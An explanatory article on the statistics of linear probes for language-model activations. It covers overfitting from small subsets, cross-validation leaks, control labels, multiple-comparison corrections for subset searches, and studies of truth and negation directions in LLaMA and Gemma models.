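A linear probe on a 64-neuron layer has 65 adjustable numbers: 64 weights and a threshold. Splitting 1,000 examples eight ways and training a probe on each part raises the total to 520 without adding any data. With so few examples per adjustable number, probes can fit labels that have nothing to do with the activations, so a perfect score on the training data may only mean that the subsets are small.

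### How many labelings a probe can fit

Cover counted how many of the possible labelings of n points a flat surface can separate, in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964) and again in a better-known 1965 paper. The count assumes that the points are in general position, which excludes coincidences such as three points on one line in the plane. In d dimensions, a linear probe can separate up to d + 1 such points however they are labeled. With 2(d + 1) points, it can separate exactly half of all possible labelings.

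In the plane, a line can separate all 8 labelings of three points, 14 of the 16 labelings of four points, and 32 of the 64 labelings of six. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labelings that a line cannot separate are XOR and its opposite.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the result by adding one point at a time. Each separable labeling of the old points extends to at least one separable labeling of the new set, and to two if some separating surface can pass through the new point, since shifting that surface slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the surface to pass through a point reduces the dimension by one, so the number of labelings that extend in two ways equals the number of separable labelings of the old points in one fewer dimension. Adding up these steps gives a sum of binomial coefficients.

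The fraction of labelings that a probe can separate therefore equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With d + 1 points there are only d tosses, so the probability is 1. With 2(d + 1) points there are 2d + 1 tosses, so getting at most d heads is as likely as getting at least d + 1, and the probability is 1/2.

A linear probe trained on 1,000 pooled points in 64 dimensions has effectively no chance of fitting random labels perfectly, because that chance equals the probability of at most 64 heads in 999 fair coin tosses. Splitting the data eight ways leaves 125 points in each subset, and a probe can separate about 67% of the possible labelings of 125 points. The share falls to half at 130 points. Holding out a fifth of each subset for testing leaves 100 training points, which raises the share to 99.9%. Perfect training accuracy in all eight subsets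 would then be normal even if the labels were random.

In a large language model, splitting the data into subsets hardly affects training accuracy. With 5,120 dimensions, a probe can separate any labeling of up to 5,121 points, which covers both a subset of 300 examples and a pooled set of several thousand. Reed and Marks (1999) point out in *Neural Smithing* that the training data may then be separable even if the rule behind the labels isn't linear. So a pooled probe may fit an XOR perfectly in training and still fail on new data. They also mention a rule of thumb from linear regression to use at least three training examples per dimension, which would be 192 examples for 64 dimensions and 15,360 for 5,120.

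Real activations may not be in general position. In the BlueDot puzzle network, the ReLU sets 53 of the layer's 64 neurons to zero for nearly every text, so a probe on that layer can fit fewer labelings than 64 coordinates would normally allow.

### Test accuracy and the cost of few examples

Fitting random labels perfectly doesn't help a probe classify new examples. If the labels are coin tosses and the test examples are independent of the training set, the expected test accuracy is 50% in any number of dimensions.

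Cover also calculated how well the training data determine the label of a new point. He called a point ambiguous if two surfaces that both separate the training data would label it differently. For randomly chosen separable labels, 125 training points in 64 dimensions leave 90% of new points ambiguous. With four training points per dimension, the share is still about a third. An ambiguous point can still get the right label, since training methods tend to put the surface midway between the classes and real classes tend to form clusters, two effects that Cover deliberately left out of his calculation.

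With a clean test set, the main cost of small subsets is that a probe may miss a signal that is there. Suppose the clusters are round with spread σ, the class means are a distance D apart, and the probe direction is the difference between the class means of n training examples, half of them positive. Errors in the estimated means tilt this direction, and the distance between the classes along it shrinks to about

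D² / √(D² + 4σ²d/n)

With D = 3σ, the true direction gives an AUC of 0.98. In 64 dimensions, a direction estimated from 100 examples still gives 0.97. In 5,120 dimensions, a direction estimated from 2,400 examples gives 0.94, and one estimated from 240 examples gives only 0.74. The drop in AUC is usually smaller in practice, because activations vary mostly along far fewer directions than the layer has neurons.

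Some features seem to need very few training examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and for dishonest answers with as few as one to ten positives. Compared with training on equal numbers, adding hundreds or thousands of negatives raised the average AUC of the five best types of probe by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared. So when one cell of the within-subset test is very small, it seems better to keep the surplus training examples and weight the classes equally than to discard them. The test set should still be balanced, as theirs was.

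Other features need more data than spam, which is an easy concept for a language model. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on 10 to 590 synthetic conversations, with eight random draws at each size. Half of the eventual improvement took a median of 22 examples for detecting high-stakes situations and 164 for detecting whether a reply followed the user's instruction. Because no fixed minimum will suit every target, plotting test AUC against the number of training examples is more informative. If a subset probe's curve is still rising, a low AUC is little evidence that the subset lacks a linear signal.

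The difference came mostly from the variety of conversations. Within one kind of conversation, about 7 to 11 examples produced half the improvement for every concept. For instruction-following, a mixed training set needed about five times as many examples as a set containing only the kind being tested, because what a probe learned from one kind transferred poorly to the others. A subset probe can therefore beat a pooled probe trained on the same number of examples simply because all of its examples are relevant. Conditional linearity requires the pooled probe to keep failing as its training set grows.

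### How precise a test score is

If a probe performs at chance, its accuracy on n independent test examples has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The standard error of the AUC, shown here for balanced classes, is slightly larger.

| Test examples | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error of AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 points | 0.12 |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.08 |
| 375 | 2.6 points | 0.03 |
| 1,500 | 1.3 points | 0.015 |

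A probe that is guessing scores within two standard errors of 50% about 95% of the time. With 50 test examples, scores of 38% and 62% are both consistent with guessing. In the eight-way split, each subset has only 25 test examples, so the probe for one of the eight could easily score 65% by luck.

Cross-validation uses the data more fully by dividing the examples into parts called folds, testing on each fold a probe trained on the others, and averaging the scores. The average still varies more than the table suggests, because the probes depend on which examples happened to be collected. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, simulated two normally distributed classes that a linear classifier could separate with 75% accuracy, and compared the cross-validated accuracy with accuracy on 10,000 new points. From these simulations and from brain-imaging data, he gives bounds that contain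 about 90% of the errors: ±15 points for 30 examples, ±10 for 100, ±6 for 300 and ±3 for 1,000. For 100 examples, the coin-toss calculation gives only ±7.

The variation between folds doesn't give reliable error bars, because any two folds share most of their training data and their scores therefore aren't independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, intervals based on that variation were at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulations to AUC and also found that the intervals were often too narrow.

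One of Varoquaux's demonstrations uses an XOR target. He took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places, and reversed the labels in every second session. A decoder trained on all the sessions should score 50%, even though faces and places may be easy to tell apart within the odd or even sessions. He tried nearly 50 standard analysis methods. With 12 sessions, their scores ranged from 44% to 52%. With six sessions, the best reached 57%, and with four it reached 71%. These high scores come partly from trying many methods, but they also show how a small dataset can make a pooled decoder seem to work when it doesn't.

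### When the test set depends on the training set

A score of 50% is expected only if the training and test sets are independent. Splitting a fixed dataset in two can make them dependent, which can raise or lower scores.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each test fold contains one example. Suppose a dataset has five positives and five negatives, and the classifier always predicts the more common training label, regardless of the activations. When the held-out example is positive, the training set has four positives and five negatives, so the classifier predicts "negative". It likewise predicts "positive" when the held-out example is negative, so its accuracy is 0%.

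*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) describes this as a leak, because the average training label reveals the held-out label exactly. The leak also affects AUC. A logistic probe with a very strong weight penalty would output roughly the share of positives in its training set, which is 4/9 for every held-out positive and 5/9 for every held-out negative. Pooling these scores ranks every positive below every negative, so the AUC is 0. The bias is weaker but still present when each fold holds several examples, and it disappears when every fold has the same number of positives and negatives.

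A feature other than the label can cause the same problem. In the discussion of *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Sam Marks, who wrote the post, tried to explain why some of his probes had scored well below 50%. He had used two datasets of about 1,500 statements each, one about which countries cities are in and the other made up of their negations. The activations had 5,120 dimensions. He trained logistic regression on a random 80% of each dataset and tested it on the rest.

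Marks suggested that the probes had picked up on individual words. Suppose ten statements mention India, five true and five false. If five true and three false statements are in the training set, the two left for the test set are both false. A probe that learns to associate India with truth will get both wrong. Because the full dataset is exactly balanced, any accidental association in the training set is reversed in the test set. With 5,120 dimensions and only 2,400 training statements, the probe can easily learn such associations. When Marks repeated the experiment with 10,000 generated texts, the probes no longer scored far below 50%. Those texts also had different content, so the larger sample may not be the only reason.

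Pairing each statement with its negation makes this effect stronger. Suppose a probe detects only the city and gives each statement the label that its partner had in training. A random 80/20 split puts the partner of a test statement in the training set 80% of the time, and the probe gets all of those wrong. If it labels half of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 10%.

Putting a statement in the training set and its negation in the test set can also create a false appearance of conditional linearity. A pooled probe can learn to associate a city with the training statement's label, which is the wrong label for the test statement. This lowers the pooled probe's accuracy but doesn't affect probes trained separately on affirmative and negated statements, provided each city appears only once in each subset. Keeping each pair together in training or in testing prevents the problem.

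Related examples inflate a probe's test score when they share a label and appear in both the training and test sets. Suppose a dataset contains ten paraphrases of each of 50 questions, and all paraphrases of a question share one random label. After a random split, nearly every test paraphrase has another paraphrase of the same question in the training set. If paraphrases of a question have similar activations, the dataset effectively has only 50 points, and a probe in 64 dimensions can fit any labeling of them. The probe can then score close to 100% on the test set. This happens more easily in small subsets because they contain fewer distinct questions. Varoquaux similarly warns against putting brain scans from one person's sessions on both sides of a split.

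Related examples also make the standard errors too small. If examples come in groups of m and the probe's successes have a correlation of ρ within a group, n examples carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, 500 test examples are equivalent to about 91 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 2.2 points to 5.2.

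### Control labels and shuffled labels

A control-label test measures how much a probe gains by recognising recurring items. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each distinct word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Most words in the test set also occur in training, so a probe can do well on this task by memorising each word's label. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on part of speech and 71.2% on the control labels. An MLP probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP.

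For the within-subset test, the recurring item might be a city or a template. The experimenter gives each one a random label, then trains subset probes on these labels using the original train-test split. Test scores well above 50% mean that the same items appear in both the training and test sets.

Selectivity is a warning sign and shouldn't be treated as a corrected accuracy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a probe that was selective by other measures scored 74.48% on control labels, and it questions the assumption that only the probe can produce such a score. An activation that encodes which word is present already contains most of the information the control task needs.

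Shuffling the labels across individual examples shows how high a score can get by chance with this sample size and procedure. Labels should be shuffled within each subset to preserve its class balance, and every step of the analysis should be repeated after each shuffle. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) averaged ten shuffles, which is enough for a baseline but too few for a significance test. Even if the real score is higher than all ten, the p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. With 999 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. When examples come in groups with a shared label, labels should be shuffled between whole groups.

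Shuffling labels can also test whether a probe relies on a suspected shortcut, if the shuffle leaves that shortcut intact. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's written reasoning into a run without reasoning would produce the correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could have predicted success from position alone. To test this, they shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link to individual questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC across 25 tasks was 0.836 with the real labels and 0.552 with the shuffled ones, so position explained little of the result.

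### Random partitions and smaller pooled sets

Replacing the conditioning feature with a random partition shows whether splitting alone improves the scores. Each random part should have the same number of positives and negatives as the subset it replaces, and should keep related examples together. In a clear case of conditional linearity, every random part contains both directions, so the class means stay nearly equal and test scores stay near chance. For example, "country" should remain unreadable in random halves of the BlueDot texts, even though splitting them by food makes it readable. If random parts do as well as the real subsets, the conditioning feature isn't responsible for the improvement. Repeating the test with a few hundred random partitions gives a range of scores to compare with the real result. The test doesn't detect a conditioning feature constructed from the target, because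 a random partition discards the rule that created the subsets.

Subset probes may do worse than a pooled probe only because they have less data. To check this, a second pooled probe can be trained on as many examples as one subset probe. Suppose the full pooled probe has an AUC of 0.94 and the subset probes have 0.74. If the smaller pooled probe also has 0.74, the difference in sample size probably explains the whole gap. The full pooled probe is still needed, because the smaller one may also fail for lack of data.

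### Choosing the penalty and the split

A stronger penalty on the weights reduces overfitting, but choosing its strength based on test scores uses the test set for training. Mehrafarin and Konstas avoided this with nested cross-validation. They divided the questions into five folds, and for each test fold they compared eight penalty strengths using only the other four folds. All the activations from one question stayed in the same fold. Keeping them together matters a lot in their data, where a typical task had 250 questions but tens of thousands of activations.

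With 100 training examples, a score on an inner fold of 20 has a standard error of 11 points, so the chosen penalty may be little better than a random choice. A reasonable alternative is to fix the penalty in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their main results to imitate a situation in which positives are too scarce to set any aside. The pooled probe and the subset probes should all use the same rule for choosing the penalty, though it may select different strengths for them.

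Repeating the whole procedure over many grouped splits shows how much the result depends on how the data is split. The spread of those scores isn't a confidence interval, because every split reuses the same examples, and more splits don't add data to a small dataset. One way to get an interval is to set aside a separate test set, keep the trained probes fixed, and resample whole groups from the test set with replacement. The interval should be for the difference between the subset and pooled scores on the same test examples, since that is what the claim is about. It still leaves out the variation from training on a different sample, which only new training data can show directly.

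## False positives from searching many subsets

Suppose a pooled probe fails, so an analyst splits the texts by whether they mention food, and the subset probes fail too. The analyst then tries splitting by questions, by colours, and by both, and in one subset the probe gets 34 of 50 test examples right. The write-up describes only that subset. A probe that guessed at random would get 34 or more right only 0.8% of the time, but that figure applies to a single test chosen beforehand. Statisticians call this selective reporting p-hacking, after the p-value, which is the probability, when there is no real signal, of a result at least as good as the one observed.

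### Searching without meaning to

Researchers can p-hack without intending to deceive. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) argue in *False-Positive Psychology* that it happens because researchers are often unsure which analysis is best and hope for a significant result. They simulated experiments with no real effect and let the analyst choose between outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, adjust for gender, or drop one of three conditions. Each option alone raised the false-positive rate from the nominal 5% to between 7.7% and 12.6%, and all four together raised it to 60.7%.

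"False-Positive Psychology" also reports a real experiment, in which students who heard "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard another song (p = 0.040). The short version of the write-up mentioned 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for the father's age. The full version added 14 more students, a third song, about ten other measures, and a check of the results after roughly every ten participants. Without the adjustment, p was 0.33. An analyst running a probing experiment has similar freedom to change the layer, generate more texts after a disappointing result, or leave out an awkward category of text.

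Even an analyst who runs only one test can have this problem. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, describe researchers who choose a sensible analysis after seeing the data, but would have chosen a different, equally sensible one if the data had been different. An analyst might plot the activations, see that the food texts look well separated, and test only that split. In another sample, the plot might have suggested splitting by questions. The p-value doesn't account for those other possible tests.

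Gelman and Loken pay particular attention to interactions, where an effect differs between groups. They discuss a study reporting that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Obama and married women more likely to vote for Romney. The opposite pattern, or the same effect in all women, would also have fitted a plausible story. Conditional linearity has the same structure, with u as the main effect and w as the interaction in the four-means formula. Analysts usually start looking for w after finding that u is missing. Gelman and Loken consider this a reasonable way to do science and often do it themselves, but they object to taking the resulting p-value at face value.

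### Counting the subsets

An analyst studying country in the BlueDot network has seven other features to split by. Each gives two subsets, for 14 in all. The 21 pairs of features give four subsets each, or 84, and the 35 triples give eight each, or 280. That makes 378 subsets to probe at a single layer. In a language model, repeating a search of this size at four layers and three token positions would take 4,536 probes, and trying three penalty strengths would raise that to 13,608. Trying several random seeds, which can change the train-test split or the starting point of an MLP probe, would multiply the count again.

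The number of subsets to search grows quickly with the number of features. *Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which addresses a different question, builds 663 valid four-cell grids from pairs of 37 features. An analyst looking for conditional linearity could take either feature in a grid as the target and split the data by the other, giving 1,326 splits and 2,652 subsets.

With 50 test examples, a probe that guesses at random gets 32 or more correct about 3.3% of the time. Across 20 independent subsets, the chance of at least one such score is 1 − 0.9675²⁰, or about 48%. If the analyst also counts 18 or fewer correct as a sign of a reversed code, the chance rises to 74%.

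The full within-subset test is much harder to pass by luck, because both subset probes have to succeed. Two independent probes that guess at random both get 32 or more of 50 right only 0.1% of the time, so the chance of this happening in at least one of 20 splits is about 2%. The risk of a false positive is greatest when the analyst accepts a single subset where the probe succeeds and concludes that the network encodes the feature only there. That claim needs a test of the difference between the subsets, as *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews* recommends for medical trials. If one subset probe gets 32 of 50 right and the other gets 27, the gap is 10 percentage points with a standard error of about 10, which is little evidence that the subsets differ.

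### Star signs and aspirin

*Current misconception 3* (Peto, 2011) describes how researchers used a heart trial called ISIS-2 to show that subgroups can mislead. The trial randomly assigned about 17,000 patients with suspected heart attacks to aspirin or a placebo. Within a month, 804 of the 8,587 patients on aspirin had died of vascular causes, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 on the placebo. The researchers then divided the patients by star sign and picked out the least promising signs. Among patients born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on the placebo, so aspirin seemed useless for them. For Capricorns, it seemed to halve the death rate.

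This is the reverse of a false positive in probing, because the pooled result was right and searching subgroups made a real effect seem to vanish in one of them. Testing the difference between groups doesn't fix the problem by itself. A rough calculation from the death counts gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between Libra and Gemini and the other ten signs. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the two signs as if someone had named them in advance, when there are 66 ways to choose two signs from twelve.

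*A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a subgroup analysis that affected treatment. It came from a 1978 trial of aspirin after transient ischaemic attacks (brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain). Only 179 of the 585 patients were women, and the analysis suggested that aspirin didn't prevent strokes in women. The US Food and Drug Administration approved this use of aspirin only for men, and didn't extend the approval to women until 1998.

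### Raising the bar

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests and an overall rate of 5%, each test must have a p-value of at most 0.0025. A guessing probe gets 35 or more of 50 right 0.33% of the time and 36 or more right 0.13% of the time, so the threshold rises to 36. The last column of the table gives the chance that a probe with a true accuracy of 70% reaches the threshold.

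| Tests | Chance that at least one guessing probe gets 32 or more right, if independent | Bonferroni bar, out of 50 | Chance that a 70% accurate probe passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% | 32 | 86% |
| 20 | 48% | 36 | 45% |
| 378 | over 99.9% | 39 | 14% |
| 4,536 | over 99.9% | 41 | 4% |

The second column assumes independent tests, but real subsets overlap. A text that mentions food and asks a question belongs to both the food subset and the question subset, so lucky scores tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one lucky score is lower than the table shows. If all 20 tests were identical, the chance would be 3.3%, the same as for a single test. In one simulation by Simmons and colleagues, the analyst tested two correlated measures and their average. The false-positive rate was 9.5%, compared with 14.3% for three independent tests.

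The Bonferroni correction is valid even when the tests depend on each other, because the chance of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. But it is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap heavily.

A more serious difficulty is knowing what number to divide by. Simmons and colleagues reject this kind of correction as a general solution because it is often unclear how many choices contributed to a result, and deciding how to count them gives the analyst another choice. The correction works well when a script lists every combination it searches, but not when an analyst searches informally by looking at plots.

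False discovery rate control is a more lenient alternative. It limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, rather than the chance of getting even one. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 2 × 0.05/m and so on, where m is the number of tests. It finds the last p-value that meets its limit and accepts that result and all those before it.

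Suppose a probe classifies 40, 37, 35, 34 and 32 of 50 examples correctly in the five best of 20 subsets. The p-values are about 0.00001, 0.0005, 0.003, 0.008 and 0.03, and the corresponding limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125. The first four subsets pass under this procedure, but only the first two pass under Bonferroni. The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. If the 20 tests may depend on each other in any way, the limits must be divided by about 3.6.

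This is a good way to list candidate splits for further study. It is less suitable for a paper built around one split, because the 5% is an average over the whole list, and the weakest results in the list are more likely to be false than the strongest.

### Repeating the search on shuffled labels

A permutation test can account for the overlap between subsets without an explicit estimate of it. The analyst shuffles the target labels, reruns the entire search over subsets, layers and penalty strengths, and records the best score. After 999 shuffles, the p-value is (1 + k)/1,000, where k is the number of shuffled searches whose best score equals or beats the best real score. Shuffling labels for the winning subset alone would not be enough, because that compares the best of many real scores with shuffled scores that were not selected in the same way.

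Shuffling labels only among texts with the same value for every conditioning feature preserves each subset's class balance. With seven features and 1,500 texts, there are 128 such groups of about 12 texts each. With many more features, most groups would contain a single text and the shuffle would change nothing. The analyst would then have to search fewer features or collect more texts.

This test checks whether the activations carry any signal about the target. If the target already has a weak pooled signal, the real search can beat the shuffled ones even though no split helps. To test the splits, the analyst can keep the activations and target labels fixed and shuffle the conditioning features among texts with the same target label, keeping each text's seven values together. The analyst then records the largest gain of a subset probe over the pooled probe. This extends the earlier random-partition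 check to the whole search.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Repeating a search of 4,536 subsets 1,000 times means training about 4.5 million probes, although linear probes on small subsets are quick to train. The search also has to follow a fixed procedure, because a computer can't repeat choices the analyst made by intuition. A split built from the target can still pass the test, for the reasons given in the discussion of trivial splits.

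### What strict correction can miss

A strong conditional code is likely to pass any of these corrections. In *Solving the BlueDot puzzle*, accuracy on country reached 93% once the food sign was taken into account. A subset probe that accurate would typically get 46 or 47 of 50 right, well above every threshold in the table. A weaker code can easily fail the corrections, as the last column of the table shows. Peto makes the same point about medicine, where subgroup analyses are often too insensitive to detect important differences.

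Limiting the search to single features would reduce the correction, but could miss codes that depend on several. *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* describes a network with such a code, built by the participant who found the bullseye. Three features (question, number and colour) jointly select one of eight neurons, and that neuron stores whether the text mentions a country. The selected neuron held the right value for 99.0% of test texts, while a pooled linear probe reached only 63.6%. Splitting the data by all three features lets a linear probe read country, because each subset then uses a single neuron, but each subset contains only about an eighth of the data.

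A pooled quadratic probe read the same code with about 99% accuracy. Running one flexible probe before any splits can therefore help decide whether a search is worthwhile, because it uses all the data and counts as one test. High accuracy doesn't show that a split will work, as the earlier ring illustrated. *Solving the BlueDot puzzle* also describes a network that stores sentiment as a similar ring in two reserved coordinates of the change between layers. The angles on this ring are unrelated to any label, so searching through the other seven features one at a time, using only those two coordinates, could find only false positives.

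### Choosing in advance and confirming afterwards

If the analyst chooses one split before looking at the data, no correction for multiple comparisons is needed. The analyst should also decide beforehand on the layer, the training method and the direction of the expected result, such as that a probe trained on food texts will rank the other texts in reverse order. Peto accepts that a single subgroup analysis planned in this way deserves somewhat more trust than others, but warns that several planned subgroups can still give wrong answers.

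However, the analyst may not know in advance which subsets to test. Nanda, for example, found the right split for Othello-GPT only after looking at its neurons. Gelman and Loken say they could never have formulated their own most important hypotheses ahead of time.

Researchers can search as many subsets as they like if they then test the chosen split on data not used in the search. That test needs no correction for the search, however long or informal it was. *Best practice for analysis of shared clinical trial data* notes that international guidance on trial statistics treats most subgroup investigations as exploratory. A split found by searching should be treated the same way until it passes such a test.

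An analyst who can collect new data is more likely to detect a weak code by retesting the highest-scoring subsets. Suppose a search covers 378 subsets with 50 test examples each, and only one subset has a real code, which a probe reads with 70% accuracy. If the probes on the other subsets guess at random and independently, the real one has about a 73% chance of scoring in the top five. If it does, testing those five on 200 new examples each, with a correction for five tests, will almost certainly confirm it. The strict correction for all 378 tests, applied to the original data, would find it only 14% of the time.

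The advantage disappears without new data. If the search already had 100 test examples per subset, a strict correction on all of them would find the same code 63% of the time, compared with about 50% if half were used to choose five candidates and half to confirm them. Setting data aside can still be better, because it works even when nobody can count how many subsets the search tried, and because selection doesn't inflate the score on the untouched half.

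That inflation can be large. Gelman and Loken report that Nosek, Spies and Motyl found a large and statistically significant link between political attitudes and perceptual judgement, then repeated the study with a new sample and a fixed plan. The first result implied a more than 99% chance that the second study would succeed, but the second study's p-value was 0.59. The power estimate was probably wrong because it relied on an effect size that was partly due to luck.

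The confirmation has to repeat the original analysis exactly. Simmons and colleagues warn that "conceptual" replications, which test the same idea in a different way, let the researcher make new choices. If country depends on food in one network, finding that it depends on sentiment in another wouldn't confirm that result. The reserved data are also no longer untouched after one use, so an analyst who returns to them with a second candidate after the first fails has run two tests.

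### A search reported in full

The participant who fitted the quadratic probe to the BlueDot network gives a good example of reporting a search in full. Before studying the geometry, they checked whether the country label was a simple combination of two other labels. They compared it with the XOR, AND and OR of all 21 pairs of the other seven features, for a total of 63 checks. They published the whole table and concluded that the best match, 51.2%, was noise.

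The participant's other label counts cover 1,500 texts. If these checks used the same texts, each match rate has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the best of the 63 is within one standard error of 50%. The best of 63 independent coin-toss comparisons would typically be about 53%. The observed maximum is lower, perhaps because the checks overlap or used more texts.

The full table also implies a slightly better match than the reported best, which the participant didn't mention. The lowest match was 48.6%, for "colour or food", so the opposite formula, "neither colour nor food", matches 51.4% of the time. This result is just as consistent with noise as the reported best. Readers couldn't have found it if the participant had published only the top result.

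### What to disclose

Simmons and colleagues ask authors to list every variable and condition they used, and suggest the word "only" to show that the list is complete, as in "we tested only these seven features". They don't think that posting the data is a substitute, since readers shouldn't have to rerun an analysis to discover what it left out. For a claim of conditional linearity, a report should give:

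- every conditioning feature considered, including those dropped after a look at a plot, and how deep the combinations went
- the layers, token positions, seeds, penalty strengths and types of probe tried, with the total number of tests
- when the analyst chose the reported split, and what they had already seen
- the rule for deciding how many texts to collect, and the results with any excluded texts put back
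- the pooled score and the scores for both subsets, with the number of test examples in each of the four cells
- the scores of all the other splits, or at least their distribution
- the correction used, or the best scores from the shuffled searches
- the result on untouched data, including any confirmation attempts that failed

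## What has been found in language models

In ordinary language models, the best-studied candidate for conditional linearity is truth. The target feature is whether a statement is true, and the conditioning feature is whether it contains a negation. For example, negating the true affirmative statement "The city of Paris is in France" gives the false statement "The city of Paris is not in France." According to *Truth is Universal*, Azaria and Mitchell trained an MLP classifier to detect truth from a model's activations using only affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that the classifier failed on negated statements and concluded that it had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data.

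### Truth and negation

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a cause using LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They built simple statements from templates, including city locations, 354 Spanish translations and 1,980 comparisons of the form "x is larger than y", and negated the first two kinds by inserting "not". For each statement they took the activation at the final full stop, because swapping activations around that position changed whether the model labelled the statement true or false.

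In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false city statements separated along one direction if they contained "not" and along the opposite direction if they didn't. The two directions were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. In the four-means formula, w dominates in the early layers, u and w are about equal in length around layer 12, and u dominates later. For "larger than" and "smaller than" statements, true and false separated along opposite directions in the 13-billion-parameter model but along a common direction in the 70-billion-parameter one.

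Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association matches truth in affirmative statements and is the opposite of truth in negated ones. Association would then be an XOR of truth and negation, similar in form to disc ownership in Othello-GPT.

The probabilities that the largest model assigned to the texts fit this account. Log probability correlated with truth at 0.85 for affirmative city statements and −0.63 for negated ones (0.95 and −0.89 for the Spanish translations). But probability can't be the whole explanation, because truth probes were much better overall at recognising truth than probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text. The latter did worse than chance on some datasets where probability and truth were negatively correlated.

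Adding negated city statements to the training data improved transfer to other datasets, mostly because the probes became more accurate on negated Spanish translations. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were more than 95% accurate on the affirmative translations. At the layers tested, one direction therefore worked well for statements as different as number comparisons and translations.

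### A general direction and a reversing one

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler estimated the two components separately. They mainly studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and found similar structure in five other models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their data covered six topics, with 164 to 1,496 affirmative statements each and a negated version of every statement. They described each activation as the sum of its dataset's average, a general truth direction (u) that keeps its sign, and a "polarity-sensitive" direction (w) that changes sign with negation.

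The directions were fitted on five topics and tested on the sixth. The general direction had an AUC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mixture of the two directions, which explains why it transfers badly.

An ordinary logistic probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements was 94.6% accurate on unseen topics. The feature is therefore not conditionally linear. Its direction rotates between the two kinds of statement, but a single probe can still use a large component of it. Gemma-7B comes somewhat closer to conditional linearity, since Bürger and colleagues report that using the polarity-sensitive direction as well as the general one would allow much higher accuracy in that model.

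The paper's classifier scores a statement along the general direction and separately for negation, then gives both scores to a logistic probe. The negation score can shift the threshold but can't reverse the direction. The classifier's accuracy on unseen topics was 93.9%, about the same as the ordinary probe's.

After the researchers removed the general and reversing directions from the training activations, a linear probe could still separate true from false city statements, so the model also had directions that tracked truth within a single topic. True and false number comparisons separated along the general direction but not along the reversing one, which suggests that the model doesn't treat every statement as either affirmative or negated.

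### The answer depends on the layer

The choice of layer 12 matters a great deal. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, a probe trained on affirmative city statements was nearly perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, but by the middle layers the probe transferred well to them.

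They also found that at layer 7 the reversing direction explained about 0.38 of the variation related to truth, while the general direction explained about 0.1. At layer 12 each explained about 0.33, and in later layers the general direction explained more than the reversing one. The two-dimensional picture in *Truth is Universal* therefore seems to describe one stage of the model's processing.

Layers 4 to 10 are the strongest candidate for conditional linearity here, but a transfer AUC near 0 isn't enough to establish it. If the shares at layer 7 are proportional to the squared lengths of u and w, then u is about half as long as w. If the clusters are also round, u and w are at right angles, and each subset probe has an AUC of 0.999, then the transfer AUC would be about 0.04, but a pooled probe would reach 0.92. A probe trained on balanced affirmative and negated statements would show whether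 these layers are conditionally linear.

Besides negation, the type of task and the instructions in the prompt also change the result. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple facts became readable in early to middle layers, but the truth of arithmetic, or of claims that require counting cities in a list, became readable much later. Probes for these harder tasks also settled less clearly on a stable direction in the late layers. Telling the model to judge whether a statement was correct changed the probe directions and could improve transfer to factual statements.

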